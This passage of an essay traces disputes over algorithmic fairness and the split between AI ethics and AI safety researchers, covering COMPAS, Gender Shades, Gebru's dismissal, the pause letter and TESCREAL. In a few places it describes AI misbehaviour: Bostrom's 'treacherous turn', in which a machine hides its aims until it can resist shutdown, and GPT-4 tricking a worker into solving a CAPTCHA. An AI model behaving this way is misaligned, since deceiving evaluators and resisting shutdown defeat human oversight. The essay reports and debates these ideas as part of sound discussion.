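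Northpointe defended its product with the figures in the third row. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected the finding of bias and accused the reporters of ignoring that the two groups reoffended at different rates. By the company's preferred measures, a high score meant much the same thing for both groups. The company also alleged technical errors. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* conceded one, which affected four of 10,985 records and did not change the result.

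### Why both could be right

Mathematicians soon proved that no imperfect score could have satisfied both sides. Suppose 500 people in one group of 1,000 defendants will reoffend, but only 400 in another group of 1,000. A tool treats the groups alike in that it flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each, and 60% of the people it flags in each do reoffend. In the first group it must flag 500 people, 300 correctly and 200 wrongly. Those 200 are 40% of the 500 who would not reoffend. In the second group it must flag 400 people, 240 correctly and 160 wrongly. Those 160 are only 27% of the 600 who would not reoffend. A person who would not reoffend is therefore much more likely to be flagged in the first group than in the second, although nobody designed the tool to produce that difference.

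Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general rule:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, FPR is the share of non-reoffenders the tool flags, and FNR is the share of reoffenders it misses. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have the same FPR and FNR. In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

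In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result about three fairness conditions for the scores themselves. A given score should correspond to the same probability of reoffending in each group. The average score of people who will reoffend should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of people who will not. All three conditions can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem also applies to human judges, so returning to their unaided estimates would not avoid the conflict.

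The proofs did not establish that COMPAS was fair. Chouldechova pointed out that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and showed that unequal error rates could lead to unequal punishment. If a high score added a year to a sentence, then at the error rates ProPublica reported, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants who would not. The base rates are also open to question because they count arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a tool can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate how much crime Black defendants will commit.

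### What later studies of COMPAS found

ProPublica published its data, which became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. Three years later, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported a serious mistake in it. The reporters had meant to include only people they could follow for two years. They correctly dropped recent defendants who had not reoffended, but kept 998 who had. Removing those 998 lowers the overall rate of reoffending within two years from 45.1% to 36.2%. The rate at which COMPAS wrongly flagged people does not change, because that calculation uses only people who did not reoffend. ProPublica's main finding still held, but the mistake had a larger effect on the measure Northpointe preferred.

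*Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, examined how the scores affected defendants by comparing more than 10,000 Broward court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. Judges became much less likely to confine people with low scores and much more likely to confine people with high ones. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened. Other things may have changed in the courts at the same time, so COMPAS may not account for all of this. If it does, someone who wants fewer people confined and someone who wants racial equality could reasonably disagree about whether to keep it.

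Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness with Barocas and Hardt, now thinks the field relied too heavily on comparisons between groups. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not yet committed, based on a calculation they could not inspect. He suggests that discrimination became the main subject partly because it suited everyone in the coalition, giving computer scientists a clean mathematical problem, legal scholars an established body of law, and journalists a story whose injustice readers could see at once. He credits the movement with forcing some companies and police forces to fix their systems, but judges it "only minimally effective" at preventing harm.

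### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that face-detection software did not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. In "Gender Shades," presented at the first FAT* conference in 2018, she and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people in photographs as men or women.

Existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of light-skinned people, which could hide errors on people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and graded their skin tone on a scale that dermatologists use. All three products were between 88% and 94% accurate overall, but they misclassified the gender of 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

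The companies released improved versions within months. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a paper published in 2019, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 21% to under 2% at Microsoft, from 35% to 4% at Face++, and from 35% to 17% at IBM. Amazon's product, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. The contrast suggests public embarrassment helped, though the products might have improved somewhat anyway.

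Amazon objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are, which is what police want the technology for. The distinction is sound, but in December 2019 a much larger government study, by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, found racial differences in recognition as well. Many of the 189 algorithms it tested were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different Black or Asian people than two different white people, although the differences were small in some of the best. The following month, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after face-recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to security footage.

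In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to American police. Microsoft withdrew its tool for guessing sex and age in 2022. By then many critics had stopped asking for more accurate face recognition, because a system that recognises everyone equally well is also a better surveillance tool. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed that its police would stop arresting people based on a face-recognition match alone.

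### Company staff and company money

Gebru was working for Microsoft, one of the companies she tested, when "Gender Shades" came out. That was less unusual than it now sounds. Microsoft's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015) advertised a talk that its researcher Hanna Wallach had given at the first workshop. Later in 2018 Gebru moved to Google to lead its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. The two had just worked with colleagues to develop "model cards", short documents that describe what an AI model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Other companies adopted the idea.

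Google, Facebook and the MacArthur Foundation helped pay for the 2018 conference. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) reports that sponsors gave $365,000 for the 2022 conference, nearly half its cost, and that 71% of the sponsorship money came from companies. DeepMind, Amazon and Sony AI gave $75,000 each. Microsoft gave only $5,000, but it counted 17 accepted papers among its contributions to the meeting (Microsoft, 2022). A quarter of the 72 people on the steering committee had ties to companies that often sponsored such events.

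Sponsors' money paid for travel grants and kept fees low for students and campaigners. The rules gave sponsors no say over papers or speakers, but they could not remove subtler pressures, such as researchers avoiding topics for fear of losing a job or a grant. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argued that disclosing sponsorship was not enough and that the conference should make room for activists and open disagreement. *Introduction for the special issue* (Burrell and Metcalf, 2024) went further and argued that a small group of industrialists constrains what computer science can publish. Burrell and Metcalf told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that reviewers had discouraged several of their contributors from naming power. However, authors whose papers have been rejected are not neutral witnesses,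 and FAccT did publish Young, Katell and Krafft's attack on it.

### Protests and "ethics washing"

In 2018, Google's staff learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. Thousands signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published a set of AI principles, including a promise not to build AI for weapons. The protest worked because the company needed people who could easily find other jobs. But the promise was voluntary, and Google removed it in February 2025.

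By 2019 many technology companies had principles of this kind, which critics dismissed as ethics washing. Narayanan describes how vendors of hiring software advertised that their products had passed audits for bias but did not let outsiders test whether the products could identify good employees. One video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

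On 26 March 2019, Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics. Its eight members included Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her appointment because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. They saw the appointment as an attempt to win political favour, while others thought a council on such questions should include a conservative. Both sides could also object that the council would meet only four times a year and had no power to stop a product. One member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April.

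### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

In October 2020 Gebru and Mitchell submitted a paper to FAccT with several colleagues, including Emily Bender, the linguist who later objected to calling the divide over AI a schism. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asked whether language models were becoming too big. Google had invented BERT, one of the best known of these models, and was already using it in its search engine.

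"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" made four main arguments about large language models. First, training them uses a great deal of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change are the least likely to benefit from them. Second, a collection of text the size of the web is too large for anyone to check, and it over-represents the people who write most online. Filtering the text may make this worse, because a list of banned words can also remove what gay and transgender people write about themselves. Third, the pursuit of bigger models drew effort away from other approaches to language. Fourth, a model joins words according to how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning", so the paper called it a stochastic parrot. Readers supply the meaning themselves, and may therefore trust fluent text that nobody has vouched for. The paper recommended considering a model's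 environmental impact and expense before building it, and choosing and documenting its training data with care.

Google and Gebru agree on the basic sequence. In November a manager told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She replied that, among other conditions, she wanted to know who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and that if Google refused she would discuss a date for leaving. She also emailed an internal group, saying that the company silenced marginalised people and that its diversity programmes achieved nothing. On 2 December, while she was on holiday, Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, partly because of that email.

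Gebru said that Google fired her for raising the alarm about its research and its treatment of Black women. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned. He said that Gebru and her co-authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at a day's notice, and that this one cited 128 other works.

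"Fired" is the more accurate word, since Gebru had not resigned or set a date and Google ended her employment at once. Dean's scientific criticism was partly right. One of the paper's most striking figures for carbon emissions came from an earlier estimate, and he and other Google researchers later calculated that the true figure was about 88 times lower. That would normally be a reason to ask for a correction, not to block a paper that had yet to go through the conference's own review. The paper's argument about meaning has held up only in part. Language models have since succeeded at programming and mathematics, so comparing them to parrots is a poor guide to what they can do, but people still trust fluent answers that turn out to be false.

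More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that Gebru's departure had led some staff to doubt their place at the company, but he did not apologise for the decision. Mitchell used a program to search her email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The company locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying that she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. She said she had been fighting discrimination. In March, FAccT published the paper, listing its fourth author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and suspended Google's sponsorship.

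### Independence as a credential

Google had hired two of the field's best-known researchers to find problems, then dismissed both after they found one in an important product. Readers then had reason to wonder what other company researchers had left out of their papers, and they had no way to see papers that companies had blocked. Meredith Whittaker, who had organised protests at Google and left in 2019, argued more broadly that technology companies were capturing academic research. CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* recounts her view that they hoped to muffle critics and fend off regulation.

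The field did not apply the test consistently. In 2022 FAccT's steering committee voted to reject money from Google and Meta but accepted it from DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned. Barocas and Hildebrandt admitted that the procedure might reject only companies that had recently been in the news. Mitchell went to Hugging Face, another AI company, and kept her standing as a critic. The work also continued inside Google, where Johnson developed a test of the values in AI models during a year's internship in the AI ethics department (*Measuring the Machine*, 2026).

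Independence also limits what critics can study, because outsiders see only what a company sells or the law makes public. ProPublica could test COMPAS because Florida has strong open-records laws, and Buolamwini and Gebru could test face analysis because anyone could buy access to it. They could not have examined a product before its release in either of these ways, but Gebru's job at Google could give her that access.

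Several institutes now do this work outside the companies, though some began with help from them. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, opened in 2014 with a gift from Microsoft, where its founder, danah boyd, worked. A more recent disclosure by FAccT lists only foundations as Data & Society's funders, including MacArthur, Ford, Hewlett, Omidyar Network and Open Society. Whittaker and Microsoft's Kate Crawford founded the AI Now Institute in 2017. Buolamwini runs the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Gebru started the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, exactly a year after leaving Google, with $3.7 million from Ford, MacArthur, Open Society and others.

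Foundations have ties to the industry too. The Omidyar and Hewlett fortunes came from technology companies, and Barocas and Hildebrandt note that many foundations invest in the firms whose sponsorship a conference might want to avoid. ProPublica disclosed in its 2016 story that one of its funders had developed another risk score for courts. But foundations don't usually have a product that the research might discredit, so taking their money is easier to defend than taking Google's.

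US government funding became less reliable in 2025, when the National Science Foundation cancelled many grants that it associated with diversity or misinformation. That October ten foundations, including MacArthur, Omidyar Network, Ford and Mozilla, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on making AI serve people. The sum is large by this field's standards, but it also has to cover education, jobs, the arts and democracy. Interest in the research has kept growing, and FAccT (2026) received a record 985 papers, up from 812 the year before. Researchers who want to study harm by talking to the people affected still lack money, time and participants, according to the 93 AI safety and ethics researchers surveyed for *Studying People to Study AI*.

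## When did the two groups begin to argue against each other?

In June 2016, a month after ProPublica published its investigation of COMPAS, Kate Crawford attacked the worry about superintelligent machines in a *New York Times* article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. Crawford, who was then studying the social effects of AI at Microsoft, complained that warnings from Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences" (Crawford, 2016). She called this "hand-wringing" a distraction from software that already discriminated against people at work, at home and in court. Her examples included a Google photo app that had labelled Black people as gorillas.

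Crawford also suggested that superintelligence got so much attention because the loudest voices on the subject were "affluent white men", and an artificial predator was perhaps the biggest threat they could imagine facing. Boing Boing, a widely read blog, quoted the passage and dismissed the fears as "hypothetical science fiction disasters".

This was boundary-work, because it gave readers a reason to discount a claim about machines because of who made it. It was also a reasonable guess about what people notice, since they tend to notice dangers that could affect them. But it could not show that the danger was not real, and it explains only part of the pattern. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that people in many demographic groups, on the political left and right, take uncontrollable AI seriously, while others in the same groups do not.

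That October, Crawford repeated the charge in *Nature* with Ryan Calo, a law professor. *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) argued that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. They wanted researchers to examine what AI systems do to whole communities, with help from law, sociology and anthropology. Gieryn would call this expansion, since they were claiming a share of a subject that computer scientists had largely kept for themselves. They had a point, because ProPublica had found out how COMPAS went wrong by following what happened to thousands of defendants, which is closer to social research than to programming.

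Safety researchers seldom replied in kind. When Häggström planned his 2024 essay, he expected to describe two camps that accused each other equally of stealing attention, but he found that demands for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The safety researchers who complained to him were annoyed at being told to stop, and almost never at the ethicists' research. However, Häggström writes from the safety side, and his comparison leaves out quieter kinds of dismissal. People who have donors and publicity have little need to ask anyone else to be silent. They can ignore the other field or call its concerns "pet issues", an example given by Bristow and colleagues.

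### Early attempts at peace

Some researchers tried to stop the quarrel before it spread. In 2018 Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, proposed a reconciliation between "presentists", who wanted attention for near-term AI, and "futurists", who wanted it for long-term AI. He thought the more important division was between "intellectualists", who develop AI because it is interesting, and "societalists", who want it to benefit society. He counted both presentists and futurists as societalists, and thought they could work together to change the norms of computer science, find technical methods that make any AI more beneficial, and promote policies that cover both kinds of AI. Baum advised emphasising near-term AI in practice, because more researchers and officials cared about it.

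Baum was also doing boundary-work, but he put both camps on the same side, against engineers who did not think about consequences. The weakness of his plan was clear by 2023, when the heads of the leading AI companies were constantly talking about consequences and many critics regarded those executives as the problem.

In January 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who both led research centres at Cambridge University, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that dividing the debate into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake, and stressed the connections between the two sets of concerns. The following year Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone showed that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up four separate questions: how capable the AI systems are, how soon their effects will be felt, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. For example, neither label fits research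 on an extreme but uncertain effect of a system already on sale.

Most of these peacemakers worked at or near institutes that studied existential risk, so the offer came mainly from one side. It also offered little to critics who thought the future danger was imaginary, because they would have to accept that the danger existed before they could agree that the two subjects were connected.

### Why the argument grew

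For some years the two groups could avoid each other. Timnit Gebru described that period in a 2023 conversation with the philosopher Émile Torres, published by Truthdig as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* More than ten years earlier, an acquaintance had told her about an effective altruism conference where Peter Thiel called AI the most important thing to work on. The acquaintance explained that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighed everything else, because so many people might live in the future. Gebru found this ridiculous, but the people who believed it were "fringe", many in the field laughed at them, and she did not have to deal with them.

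Their money changed that. Gebru said that by the early 2020s such people were among the leading funders and builders of the best-known AI systems, and Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. She felt they were "preventing me from doing my job". At the end of November 2022, shortly after FTX collapsed and just as OpenAI released ChatGPT, she wrote in *Wired* that effective altruism was pushing a dangerous brand of AI safety.

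Her account fits the dates better than one based on a sudden change of ideas. The main arguments for and against worrying about superintelligence were already years old by 2022. But both groups now wanted to influence the same products, and journalists and governments had suddenly begun asking what to do about those products.

### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023. In the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, Musk and more than 1,000 others asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs refused. During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write safety rules that outside experts would enforce. The letter also proposed new regulators, legal liability for harm, and watermarks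 to identify AI-generated text and images. Over 30,000 people eventually signed it.

The Future of Life Institute had tried to appeal to more than one audience. In its letter, it asked about propaganda and lost jobs before turning to "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity, and it objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The letter's first note cited research on the risks of AI, starting with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" and including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

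The paper's writers objected to the citation. The institute had used it to support the statement that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. Gebru replied on social media, as quoted by ForkLog, that one of the biggest harms of language models comes from *claiming* that they have such intelligence. "They basically say the opposite of what we say," she wrote. She was right about the citation, because the paper had documented the risks of a program that people mistake for a mind.

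On 31 March the four listed authors, Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a joint reply. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the recommendations and noted that they had proposed watermarking in 2021, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. In a longer passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, they called the institute a "longtermist organization" whose outlook fitted a future of enhanced posthumans and space colonies. They were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed the letter.

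The reply also argued, independently of the institute's beliefs about space, that describing software as a mind leads people to trust its output too much and makes the software seem responsible for what its makers did. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," the four wrote. They asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, according to DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*.

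In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also objected that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful" than GPT-4, and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Future of Life Institute staff addressed both points the same day in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They suggested measuring power by the amount of computation used in training. They also described discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers as "deeply concerning", listed laws the institute had supported against such harms, and said that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive".

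The answer about computation was workable, though it should have been in the letter. The answer about present harms was only partly convincing. The letter dealt with propaganda, employment and corporate power, so it is unfair to say it ignored the present, but it never mentioned discrimination, and neither had the Asilomar principles six years earlier.

The two sides also disagreed about who could speak for whom. By citing the paper, the institute drew on the authority of its best-known critics, who then publicly denied it their support. By calling the institute longtermist, the critics warned the computing professionals who had signed that its cause was stranger than they realised. Some signatories may have needed the warning, but a person could want a pause, which no major lab carried out, without having any opinion about posthumans.

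### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, was leaving Google at 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected the company, and that Google had acted very responsibly.

A CNN interviewer asked Hinton about Gebru and the others who had raised concerns at Google before him. He said their concerns were not as "existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Meredith Whittaker, who had organised protests at Google, replied that Hinton had not supported Gebru and Mitchell when they were taking real risks much earlier in their careers.

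Hinton gave a fuller answer that summer, which Häggström quotes. He still considered the replacement of humanity a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but said that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". If he is right that machines might replace humanity, the ranking is hard to dispute, because that outcome would harm everyone, including the people discrimination harms. But the ranking does not mean that Gebru's concerns deserved less support from him in 2020, when Google was dismissing her for a paper about its own products and he, as its most celebrated researcher, might have helped by speaking up. Whittaker's complaint was about his conduct, and he could have conceded it without changing his mind about superintelligence.

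The episode damaged relations partly because it invited comparison between two departures from Google. Hinton, whose reputation was secure, had left on good terms and received worldwide attention for warning about AI's future dangers, while Gebru had lost her job over a warning about present ones.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called it a "coming out" for people in the industry who had voiced such worries only in private.

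The sentence did not call for a pause or a law, or criticize any company, so people who disagreed on these points could all sign it. That made it better evidence than the March letter of how widely AI researchers shared the fear. It also let the heads of companies that the March letter had accused of an "out-of-control race" appear as people warning of the danger.

Critics responded mainly to those signatures. Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The following month, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* objected that the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged nations to race for it and let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

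The complaint about who dominated the discussion was accurate for the famous names at the top of the list, although hundreds of other signatories were academics. The complaint about racing is awkward for safety advocates, because some of them founded AI companies after deciding the technology was dangerous. But it would apply equally to any true warning about a powerful weapon, including the one Manhattan Project scientists gave in 1945.

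Much of this argument took place in short posts and interviews. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think confrontation can be useful because it exposes how each community decides who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics. But they warn that confrontation through hasty blog posts and social media hardens the division, drives away newcomers and leaves little room for people with mixed or uncertain views.

### The Bletchley summit

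That summer the British government announced a summit on AI safety and put £100 million into a new taskforce. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that the field was setting its priorities too narrowly. They noted that companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products, and said that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer critical questions. They wanted a say in what "AI safety" meant, unlike the critics who rejected the term as a cover for fantasy.

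The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime code-breaking centre. His government limited it to "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models, and emphasised the dangers of criminals or terrorists misusing such models and of people losing control of them. Two days before it opened, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups, researchers and others sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. They complained that it gave a prominent place to a few large companies and hardly any to the workers and communities most affected by AI. They wrote that millions of people were already being harmed, for example when an algorithm dismissed them from a job or marked them down for a loan because of where they lived.

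Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, made a similar point in London on the first day. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, she asked, is that not existential for him? As Bristow and colleagues note, many people in AI ethics use the word this way, for whatever threatens the existence of a particular person or community. The wider meaning is effective in a speech, but it can hide the disagreement, because a government can restore the man's health plan without doing anything about extinction, and vice versa.

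The summit was less one-sided than its announced scope suggested. One of the first day's discussions covered elections, bias and inequality, and the guests included the AI Now Institute. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models but also named fairness, bias and privacy as matters to address. The objection to the guest list was stronger than the one to the agenda. A two-day meeting has to leave topics out, as the biologists did at Asilomar, but the unions had no part in deciding which ones.

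### The case on each side

The critics start with harms that have already occurred. Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, made their case in August 2023 in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that deprives workers of wages they are owed. They also described the contractors who label disturbing material so that chatbots will not produce it, work that pays little and often harms their health. In cases like these, a court or regulator can usually identify the company that sold a system, the employer or police force that used it, and the person it injured, so it can act at once. The victims also tend to have little power, so nobody is likely to act unless someone presses for it.

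Most safety advocates accept nearly all of this, but they reject the inference that undocumented dangers are unimportant. Nobody can document a catastrophe that has not happened, and human extinction would leave no one to document it. Policy based only on documented harm would therefore exclude such dangers, however likely they became.

Their own case depends on the harm being irreversible. A company can correct a biased hiring program after complaints, but people who had lost control of a superior machine might not get a second chance. Häggström explains that the machine might give little warning, because a machine with reasons to avoid being switched off would also have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn". If that is right, a clean record in tests is weak evidence of safety, and precautions have to be taken before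 the danger is proven.

Critics reply that such a theory explains away any evidence against it. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* called the May statement "ultimately unfalsifiable". Others object that safety researchers attach probabilities to catastrophe without data. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) borrows a phrase from the historian David Brock, "wishful worries", for "problems that it would be nice to have". The phrase suggests that the people who worry are enjoying themselves, but adds nothing else to the objection. These objections are fair against a prediction of doom with no date or mechanism. They are weaker against the separate steps of the argument, because researchers can test whether a model deceives its examiners or resists being shut down, and the results can support or weaken the argument.

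Safety advocates also argue that stronger systems create new kinds of danger that nobody will find by studying older ones. In its answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute gave two examples. In 2022 researchers showed that a model for designing medicines could design chemical weapons instead, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4, when prompted, could trick a human worker into solving a test meant to keep out machines. The second example is also relevant to Häggström's point that a program which only produces text could get people to act for it, contrary to the common reassurance that such a program can't do physical harm.

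Bender and Hanna denied that the systems were getting stronger in the relevant way. They wrote that language models could not understand or reason, and resembled "enormous Magic 8 Balls", the toys that answer questions at random. They added that nobody could check OpenAI's claims of new abilities because the company would not reveal its training data. The complaint about secrecy was justified, but the denial of reasoning has held up no better than the comparison with parrots. The models' later success removes the simplest reason for ignoring the possibility that they will escape control, though it does not show that they will. The critics' argument about responsibility still holds, because a company that sells a more capable product is responsible for more.

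Häggström complains that ethicists who dismiss existential risk rarely explain what is wrong with the argument for it. He is partly right, since the most sustained reply from the ethics side, by Gebru and Torres, is largely about the argument's origins.

### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres invented the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass people soon and then improve themselves rapidly. Cosmists hope that our descendants will spread through space and re-engineer it. The rationalists are the community around LessWrong. Torres, a former longtermist who turned against the movement, recalled in Truthdig that the draft of their joint paper had become unmanageable because it listed every movement that someone like Bostrom belonged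 to. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) introduced the word to a wider public, and the joint paper appeared in *First Monday* in 2024. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the paper's argument, which has roughly five steps.

1. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century tried to improve the human population by influencing who had children. Some of them also developed transhumanism, the hope of moving beyond humanity altogether.
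2. From the 1990s a second wave of eugenics pursued improvement through genetic engineering and other technologies, which could work within a single generation. Its supporters deny sharing the old prejudices, but Gebru and Torres doubt them.
3. The other movements are closely connected to transhumanism and share many members. They also share a belief that technology will bring either paradise or doom, and a preoccupation with intelligence and IQ.
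4. Billionaires who hold these ideas have paid for much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence.
5. Engineers cannot test whether a system is safe if nobody has defined what it is for. Companies are nevertheless building such systems, at the expense of workers, the environment and marginalised people, while using the language of safety to avoid being held responsible.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" and give up trying to build a machine that does everything.

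Much of the history is sound. Transhumanist email lists, LessWrong, Bostrom's institute and Thiel's money did connect the early safety movement to the first companies that tried to build AGI. Some of the evidence of prejudice is hard to dismiss. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s. Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, grants in a reply called *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the acronym describes something real. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped and the investor Marc Andreessen wants it accelerated, yet both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Andreessen once described himself as a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

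Shared intellectual origins can therefore explain why these people talk to one another, fund one another and leave the same assumptions unexamined. One such assumption affects the definition of existential risk. As Torres points out, Bostrom first defined it partly in transhumanist terms, so a comfortable world that never developed advanced technology might count as a catastrophe. Someone who does not want a posthuman future has good reason to reject that part of the definition.

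The ancestry of these ideas does not show that machines are safe. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and ProPublica used a form of regression to expose bias in COMPAS. The methods work regardless of why he wanted them. The fear of extinction also does not depend on caring about trillions of future people, because losing control of AI could kill everyone now alive. Nor did it come from only one source, since Norbert Wiener reached a version of it in 1960 through engineering and the danger of nuclear war. Brennan argues that the real disagreement is factual, since anyone who thought AI might kill everyone within 30 years would worry about it, whatever their philosophy. This is right about people who think the disaster fairly likely, but it goes a little too far, because philosophy influences how much someone will spend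 to prevent an unlikely one.

The paper does not show how many people in AI safety hold the views it describes. Gebru and Torres studied leading figures' writings, reports on their finances, and histories of eugenics. Those sources can show what founders and donors believed, but establishing what the field believes would take a survey. Gebru and Torres concede that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews". DAIR goes further on its page about the paper, describing racism, sexism and other discriminatory attitudes as "widespread within the movement to build AGI". Brennan's main complaint about Torres is that they tend to drop the caveat, so that anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas seems to hold them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise say that oversimplified stories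 survive when the two fields avoid each other, including the belief that safety researchers are uniformly committed to strong longtermism.

The acronym TESCREAL puts people who fear AI in the same group as the people racing to build it, and places both outside respectable science by tracing them to eugenics. Torres argues in Truthdig that "doomers" and accelerationists want the same future and differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everybody. That difference matters more than anything they share for a government deciding whether to permit the next model.

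The fifth step of the argument, that no set of tests covers a machine with unlimited uses, does not depend on the other four. An engineer who had never heard of Galton could agree with it, and many safety researchers would. Companies test general-purpose models for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, but passing those tests falls short of showing that a model is safe. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants and goes well beyond the six months in the pause letter.

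### Was it ever a "schism"?

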